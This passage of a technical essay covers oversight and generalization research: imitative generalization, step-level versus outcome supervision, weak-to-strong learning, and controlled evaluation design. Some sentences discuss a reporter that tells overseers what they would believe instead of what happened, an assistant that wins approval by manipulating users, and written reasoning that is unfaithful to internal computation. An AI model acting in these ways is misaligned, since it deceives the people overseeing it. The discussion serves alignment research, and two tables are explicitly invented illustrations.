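People could also judge the background knowledge that a model uses. In imitative generalization, an earlier idea of Christiano's, developers search for a body of knowledge $z$ that people find plausible and that helps them predict known labels:

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y\mid x,z)\Big].$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how probable people think $z$ is before they see the data $D$, and $P_H(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability they would give to label $y$ if they assumed $z$ was true. The search needs more of these judgements than people could make, so models learn to imitate both kinds. People then use $z^*$ to label a sample of the new inputs, and a final model learns from those labels.

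In the bird problem, $z$ might be a guide that describes each species' plumage or a list that matches species to backgrounds. Suppose a person using either one would give 99% probability to the right species in each of 1,000 training photographs. Both then score −10.1 on the second term. If people give the guide a prior probability of one in ten and the list one in a million, the totals are −12.4 and −23.9. More photographs with matching backgrounds would lower both totals equally, so the guide would stay ahead. People would then use the guide to label robins in forests, and the final model would learn from those photographs too. The person generalizes from familiar backgrounds to new ones, so the model only has to imitate the person on photographs like those it will receive.

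People already know how to recognise birds, so the method would be more useful when the training data contain lessons that nobody has time to learn. For economic forecasts, $z$ might include estimates of growth rates and rules for extending trends. Asking a model to explain its forecast would be easier, but the explanation might not match how the model computed the forecast. In imitative generalization, $z$ scores well only if people can make good predictions with it.

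The proposal has several difficulties:

- The best $z$ may be too long to read or search for. Developers could represent it as a neural network with written notes on its parts, but the notes might be wrong. A part labelled "detects red breasts" might really detect sky. People would have to notice that the network's structure made the label implausible.
- People are bad at assigning probabilities to thousands of related claims. They might only need to say whether a change makes $z$ more or less plausible, with help from AI assistants, but that could be hard too.
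- The final model has inductive biases of its own. Training it on a random sample of the new inputs allows developers to check its average accuracy, but not to find failures so rare that the sample contains none.
- The best $z$ may not contain the concepts people care about. It might predict every pixel of the vault's footage without representing anything that a person would recognise as a diamond.

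Because of the last objection, Christiano and colleagues don't think the method solves their problem. They consider the reply that people could examine $z$ directly, and that the match between its parts and familiar objects might be obvious once found. But they have no procedure for finding the match, and a reporter trained to find it could again be a human simulator.

### Grading each step of reasoning

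Someone who can't judge a whole solution may still be able to judge one step of it. In process supervision, people or another model label the individual steps of a model's written reasoning, and these labels are privileged information. Outcome supervision labels only the final result. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) also defines an intermediate version with a label at every $k$th step.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first full comparison, on primary-school mathematics. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. A step-trained verifier learned to predict whether the reasoning was correct so far, and an outcome-trained verifier learned to predict whether the final answer would be right. For each test problem, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote 96 solutions, and either a vote or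 a verifier chose among them:

| Training and selection | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers, vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions, vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, outcome-trained verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, step-trained verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The choice between the two kinds of supervision had little effect on final answers but a large effect on reasoning. One model trained on outcomes correctly answered that someone uses 12 face masks in two days, but its reasoning included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

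Surprisingly, the outcome-trained verifier agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it found recognising a correct step easier than computing the answer. They warn that the result may be particular to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. An assistant rewarded for satisfied users could succeed by manipulating them, so good outcomes would not imply good steps. Labelling each action on its own merits avoids rewarding manipulation for its later results, but the labeller must understand the action.

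*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) used far more labels and harder problems. Annotators labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, most of which were convincing but had wrong answers. A verifier based on GPT-4 estimated the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 98% give a score of 0.82, and lowering one of them to 30% reduces it to 0.25. Choosing among 1,860 solutions to each competition problem, the step-trained verifier picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-trained verifier and 69.6% for majority voting.

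The two verifiers had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using labels from the large verifier. Those trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. Step labels give more precise information about failures. If a ten-step solution is wrong, they identify the first mistake, while an outcome label leaves ten places where it could be.

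Lightman and colleagues then tested the large verifiers on recent exams, choosing among 100 solutions to each question:

| Exam | Outcome-trained | Step-trained | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics competitions | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |

The outcome-trained verifier did worse than a simple vote on all three science and calculus exams, while the step-trained verifier beat the vote on every exam. This is some of the better evidence that step labels can help under a shift, although the shift was modest. The experiment also tested only how well verifiers chose solutions, not how step labels changed the model that wrote them. When Uesato and colleagues tested their models on pre-algebra problems from another dataset, 60–70% of the answers were wrong regardless of the type of supervision.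 Lightman and colleagues think this earlier study had too few step labels to show a difference in final answers.

### When step labels are worth having

Later tests show that verifiers lose accuracy as problems get harder. *SPRM* (2026) reports scores for two verifiers built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. One learned from Lightman and colleagues' human labels, the other from automatic labels, which rate a step by how often attempts to continue from it reach the right answer. F1 combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions:

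| Test problems | Human labels, F1 | Automatic labels, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary school | 67.8 | 62.4 |
| Competition | 62.7 | 31.6 |
| Olympiad | 48.3 | 13.7 |
| Omni-MATH, also olympiad level | 41.3 | 7.7 |

Human labels held up much better, but the verifier trained on them still got only 27% of faulty solutions right in the last row, down from 48% on competition problems. Its accuracy on correct solutions fell only from 91% to 87%. On harder problems it mostly failed by missing mistakes, which is the more dangerous failure if people rely on it for problems they can't check themselves.

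How much human labels appear to help also depends on the test. In *SCAN* (2025), verifiers chose among eight solutions to each problem, and averaged 69.3% when trained on human labels and 68.3% when trained on automatic ones. A developer who looked only at final answers would have seen almost no benefit from the human labels.

Step labels may not always be necessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that reinforcement learning from outcomes needs no more data than learning from steps, up to a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can still matter in practice. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 12-step task could need 144 times as much data. The theorem also assumes that the training data cover the relevant situations well, an assumption that a distribution shift can violate.

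*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains when outcomes can substitute for step labels. If the correctness of the steps almost determines the outcome, a model that learns to predict outcomes from written solutions must also learn about the steps. If the outcome remains uncertain even when every step label is known, the model doesn't have to learn about them. Mathematics is close to the first case, while approval from a person who can't see the false footage is closer to the second. Step labels would be most valuable in the second case, if anyone could provide them.

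Labeling the steps in a model's reasoning accurately is often expensive. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in some fields it isn't even clear what makes an intermediate step correct. *DC-W2S* (2026) tries to reduce the cost in biology by selecting the more reliable labels from a noisy set. Even accurate labels cover only the reasoning the model writes down, which may differ from its internal reasoning. Training that rewards or penalizes the written reasoning can also make it less faithful to the internal reasoning.

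### What strong models learn from weak labellers

Researchers can study the problem of less knowledgeable labellers by replacing the people with a small model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels and measured

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak labeller}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak labeller}},$$

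where the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the labeller scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always beat their labellers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model provided the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when student and labeller were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest labellers. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to ordinary alignment training. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap on that task and almost never more than 20%.

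Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. This reward raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student and smallest labeller, but did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. The method can help only if the student's confident predictions are better than the labels, and it would also make a confident human simulator more confident.

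Whether a student copies a labeller's errors depends on their pattern as well as their number. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. Suppose one labeller gives random wrong answers in 20% of cases, and another is wrong only in the 10% of cases where a trick makes the camera footage misleading. A student with enough data can average out the random errors and reach 100% accuracy, but it can learn the second labeller's errors as a rule, which leaves it at 90%. The second labeller therefore produces a less accurate student despite making fewer errors. People who watch the footage resemble this labeller.

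*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations for why students outperform their labellers: greater capacity, stronger regularization, and stopping before the student has absorbed the labeller's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that, in a simplified network, the student's error can shrink as the square of the labeller's, so halving the labeller's error would cut the student's to a quarter. With other targets or stopping times, the student gains less or nothing. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning which weak labels to trust, and warns that confidently wrong labels do much more damage under distribution shift.

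Developers sometimes want a weak labeller to pass on a general idea but not its mistakes. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, call this transferring a latent concept. In their example, a small model shows GPT-3.5 how to talk like a pirate but also claims that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, when it was Paul Newman. After ordinary fine-tuning on such answers, GPT-3.5 talked like a pirate but could no longer produce words that rhyme with "instruct".

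The paper proves that a strong model fine-tuned this way doesn't learn the concept if it stays close to its original behaviour, and copies the labels' errors if it moves close to the labels. The proposed remedy is to put several of the weak answers in the strong model's prompt, have it answer each training question again, and fine-tune it on the new answers. The model infers the style from the examples but uses its own knowledge, so it names Paul Newman in pirate dialect. This resembles self-distillation from solutions, but the extra text in the prompt conveys a style instead of the answer.

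The theory behind this remedy treats the weak labeller's errors as random noise. It also requires the intended concept and its rival to give different answers on the examples in the prompt. Pirate speech and ordinary speech differ in every sentence, so a few examples are enough. But "report what happened" and "report what a person would believe" give the same answers in all 1,000 checkable vault cases. Somerstep and colleagues' guarantee therefore does not apply, however many of those cases the prompt contains.

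## Testing whether the extra information changed generalization

Before training anything, developers should write down the intended rule, the shortcut they are worried about, and at least one input on which the two give different answers. For the bird classifier, a robin in a forest is enough. If nobody can describe such an input, no test can separate the two rules. Writing these down first also stops people from deciding afterwards that whichever test improved was the one that mattered.

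D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to test a claim about how a model generalizes. Developers can split an ordinary test set into groups and compare the model's performance across them, collect a new test set that differs in a known way, or change one thing in a single input and see whether the answer changes. The third test is the most informative about which feature a model uses, because average accuracy on a new dataset can fall for many reasons.

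### Moving one thing at a time

A test set can change the shortcut, the concepts, or the relation between the concepts and the target. If it changes all three at once, we can't tell which change affected the score.

The shortcut is usually the easiest thing to change. Developers keep the bird and replace the background, as in TravelingBirds. A second version with plain grey backgrounds helps show why a model fails. If the model does badly only on the first version, the wrong scene is misleading it, and if it does badly on both, it can't recognise the bird without the right scene.

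In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) varied the concepts by generating 38,400 pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. An image generator prompted for this bird drew a normal Blue Jay, so they generated a second bird with a yellow crown at the same time and forced the two pictures to share much of their early structure. They used only 33 species that an existing classifier had recognised in every generated test picture, which makes it less likely that models fail just because the pictures are synthetic. A concept bottleneck shown the altered Blue Jay still predicted the normal bird's full list of attributes, including the blue crown. Bottlenecks trained on labels for individual photographs were also unreliable, so species-wide labels can't fully explain the errors.

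The relation between concepts and target changes when the same evidence should lead to a different answer. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, give the example of a sentence that some annotators consider offensive and others don't. Suppose 90% of one group call it offensive and 20% of another, equally large group do. A model that sees only the sentence does best by answering "offensive", which is wrong 45% of the time, while a model that also knows the annotator's group can be wrong only 15% of the time. A low score on this kind of test therefore doesn't prove that a model learned a shortcut. Developers should first find out the best score any model could get without knowing what had changed.

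### Four versions of the same training run

Each comparison needs four training runs that differ only in $x^*$:

- The run with no privileged information is ordinary training.
- The constant run keeps the extra layers and loss terms but replaces every $x^*$ with the same value. It shows what the design does by itself, which for TRAM was everything, as Provodin and colleagues found with their row of zeros.
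- The shuffled run uses the real values but assigns them to the wrong examples.
- The last run uses the real information.

How to shuffle the extra information depends on what it is. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a bird species the same labels, so shuffling them within a species would change nothing. A better control is to give each species another species' list. The network still has to learn 112 consistent outputs, but the "black wings" label no longer depends on the color of the bird's wings.

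All four runs need the same amount of computation and the same number of tuning attempts. If the method trains a teacher first, the ordinary model should also get the training time that the teacher used.

In self-distillation, the simplest control is a teacher that sees no solution. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, using three Qwen3 models with thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student. When tested in thinking mode, the models averaged 53.5% before training, 56.2% after learning from teachers with full solutions, and 55.4% after learning from teachers with none. So 1.9 points of the 2.7-point gain did not depend on the solutions. When student and teacher both used thinking mode in training, full solutions lowered the average to 50.7%.

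Li and colleagues also include teachers that see the solution to an unrelated problem. This is closer to shuffling, though they note that it changes the whole prompt, including its length.

### Two invented results

The next two tables use invented figures. They give species accuracy in percent, averaged over ten training runs, with a standard error of about one percentage point. The last column is for winter photographs, in which the bright males have turned brown, so brown plumage indicates different species than it did in the summer training photographs.

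| Privileged information | Familiar photographs | New backgrounds | One body part recoloured | Winter plumage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Constant | 82 | 41 | 70 | 55 |
| Shuffled | 82 | 48 | 71 | 54 |
| Real | 83 | 48 | 71 | 55 |

Training with attribute labels improved accuracy on new backgrounds by eight points, but wrong labels did just as well, so the improvement doesn't depend on what the labels mean. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would miss this. The constant had almost no effect, so the extra layers don't explain the improvement either. Perhaps having to fit many varied targets kept the network from relying as heavily on one feature. If so, a form of regularization that takes fewer resources might do the same.

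The standard error of the difference between the last two rows is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.4$ points, so the data are compatible with real labels helping or hurting by nearly three points.

In the other invented case, only the real labels help:

| Privileged information | Familiar photographs | New backgrounds | One body part recoloured | Winter plumage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 40 | 70 | 55 |
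| Constant | 82 | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Shuffled | 81 | 39 | 69 | 54 |
| Real | 82 | 52 | 70 | 55 |

Here the content of the labels changed what the model learned and improved its performance on new backgrounds by about 12 points. The model still loses 30 points when the backgrounds change, so it still uses them, and it is no better on the other two shifts. The developers can therefore claim that attribute labels make this model less dependent on backgrounds, but not that attribute labels improve generalization.

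Other patterns are easy to misread too:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Constant and real both beat none, by the same amount | The design or the tuning helps, and the annotation is unnecessary |
| Shuffled is worse than none, and real equals none | Wrong information does harm, but the right information has shown no benefit |
| Real improves familiar and shifted accuracy equally | The model is more accurate, but may be using the same rule |
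| Real improves familiar accuracy and lowers shifted accuracy | The model relies more on something that the shift breaks |

### Choosing the loss weight without target data

Most methods have a setting such as $\lambda$, the weight on the concept loss. Developers who try 20 values and keep the one that does best on shuffled backgrounds have used the test to train the model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed how much this matters by comparing three ways of choosing settings when the training data come from several domains, such as different hospitals or styles of picture. The table gives accuracy on coloured handwritten digits, where the relation between colour and label differs between domains. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training on all the domains together. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the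 same final classifier works best in every domain.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a large advantage only when researchers use data from the test domain to choose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and want researchers to disclose it.

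The other two methods are legitimate but depend on assumptions. The first uses held-out examples from the training domains, which contain the same shortcut as the training data. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that this misleads model selection. The second leaves out whole domains, which assumes that the new domain will differ from the training domains in the way the training domains differ from one another. It did worse on average than the first method in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests, although for ERM most of the gap came from the coloured digits.

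For shortcuts, leaving out domains still seems the better choice if the shortcut varies between them. Suppose developers have x-rays from hospitals A, B and C and want a model for hospital D. For each of 20 values of $\lambda$, they train on two hospitals, test on the third and rotate. They then retrain on all three with the best value and test once on the data from D. That makes 61 training runs for the real information, and the shuffled and constant controls need the same search.

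This can't work when every domain has the same perfect shortcut. Developers then have to fix $\lambda$ in advance by a rule, such as the largest value that lowers accuracy on familiar data by no more than one point, or build a small validation set where the shortcut fails. If they build one, they should also try adding its images to ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly remark that, for benchmarks that test on cartoons, the easiest solution in practice would be to label a few cartoons.

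### DomainBed and its successors

Those comparisons were part of DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets on which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times. With equal tuning, none of the eight specialized methods beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. Much of the progress reported in earlier papers had come from comparisons with weak baselines.

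*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) improved the baseline further by training longer, starting from better weights and averaging the weights over training. These changes raised ordinary training from 64.2% to 68.9% on five of the datasets, compared with 68.1% for the best earlier specialized combination. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because ERM++ also retrained on the validation data after choosing its settings. Without that step, it scored 67.7%.

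High scores may come more from pretraining than from any of these methods. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) sorted test images by how closely a pretrained model already associated them with the right label. After further training, accuracy was close to perfect on the best-matched images and could be almost zero on the worst-matched. Recent methods did no better than older ones on the poorly matched images.

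In the largest recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal. That is accurate for sentiment analysis, where the best method reached 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but not for diagnosing motor faults, where the best method reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. No method was best on every task, and one that beat ERM by five points on kitchen videos with sound came last on motor faults.

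*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) introduced a newer method that beat the alternatives by two to four points on three DomainBed datasets when the pretrained layers stayed fixed. When those layers were trained too, the method scored 95.0% in a test on photographs, and empirical risk minimization (ERM) scored 95.1%. There was little room for improvement in that test, so it doesn't show that the advantage would vanish elsewhere.

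ERM is hard to beat on these benchmarks because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a single classifier can do well on all the domains. The shortcuts that privileged information is meant to remove are a different kind of problem. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that specialized methods clearly beat ERM only when the misleading correlation was extreme, and that even then they did poorly. A developer should therefore expect a strong baseline to win on most tests, and should take a clear gain on the shortcut test seriously.

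### Models that tie until the data change

A single run of each version isn't enough, because the random seed alone can change how a model generalizes. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times with different seeds. On ordinary test images, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, it was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

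Suppose a developer trains one model with real information and one with shuffled information, and the first scores five points higher on pixelated images. The standard error of that difference is $2.4\sqrt2\approx3.4$ points, so chance could easily explain it. With ten runs of each, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points, and a five-point difference would be convincing.

Language models show the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 models that all resolved pronouns with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy. They then measured the correlation between each model's tendency to link professions with women and the actual share of women in those jobs. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. A developer could not have told from the ordinary test scores which model relied most on gender.

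Large training runs also need repeating, even though it is expensive. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of one 35-billion-parameter model differed in accuracy by more than any change to the data or training recipe had achieved. But the model reasoned in the same language in all three runs, so developers need to measure the noise separately for each outcome they care about.

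*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation between seeds to an earlier estimate of how often medical imaging papers wrongly claim to beat a rival method. The earlier estimate put the chance of a false claim above 5% in 86% of classification papers. When seed variation is included, a paper needs stronger evidence to show that its method is better.

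### Thirty questions

Small tests add noise of their own. On a benchmark of 30 questions, such as one year's AIME, each answer is worth $100/30\approx3.3$ points. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a randomly chosen question of that type, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}\approx0.091,$$

or about nine points. A score of 50% is then compatible with a true ability anywhere from about 32% to 68%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,500 questions.

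Asking each question several times reduces only part of this uncertainty. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, 12 attempts per question reduce the standard error from 9.1 points to 2.6. If it always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, more attempts don't reduce the standard error, because the uncertainty comes entirely from which 30 questions are on the test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points between random seeds used in testing.

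Comparing two models question by question removes some of the noise, since both answer the same questions. Suppose they disagree on six of the 30, and the model trained with real information is right on five of those. It scores 13 percentage points higher, but if neither model were better, a split at least that uneven would still occur 22% of the time.

### Contamination, small groups and other models

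A model may also have seen the test problems during pretraining. Robert and Qader report that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problems from memory, yet fail on benchmarks published after their training data ended. All four runs start from the same pretrained model, so none has an unfair lead, but training may simply make it easier for the model to produce memorised answers. Developers should check whether the gain is as large on problems written after the model's training data ended.

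Average accuracy can hide failures on the cases that matter. If 95% of test birds are on their usual background and a model gets 98% of those right but only 40% of the others, its average accuracy is 95.1%. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 40%. But results for small groups are noisy. When D'Amour and colleagues compared ten skin-condition models across skin types, chance easily explained the variation on a type with only 109 images, while the variation on another type, with 798 images, looked more systematic.

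Finally, developers should repeat the whole comparison, including the controls, on a different family of models, because even random training signals have raised Qwen's mathematics scores. Li and colleagues tested several families and found that gains from self-distillation were modest and depended on the model and the settings.

### Shifts that nobody built

If a model makes no errors on 3,000 test inputs, developers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1% on inputs drawn in the same way. The calculation gives no bound for any other kind of input.

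More tests help, but even 10,000 test images, each with a different combination of 20 yes-or-no features, cover less than 1% of the possible combinations. The model may have learned a rule that fails only on the untested ones. To exclude that possibility, developers have to assume something about how the model generalizes from tested inputs to untested ones, and results on the tested inputs can't confirm that assumption.

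Success on one shift may not predict success even on a similar one. Across D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers, accuracy on one kind of image corruption had no statistically clear relation to accuracy on another.

To measure how well their tests anticipate surprises, developers can wait until training is finished and then ask someone who did not work on the model to design a new shift, without saying which ones they have already tried. If the model trained with real information also outperforms the one trained with shuffled information on this shift, the benefit extends beyond the shifts the developers had in mind. If it doesn't, they have found a limit before their users do, and they will need another new shift to test the next version.
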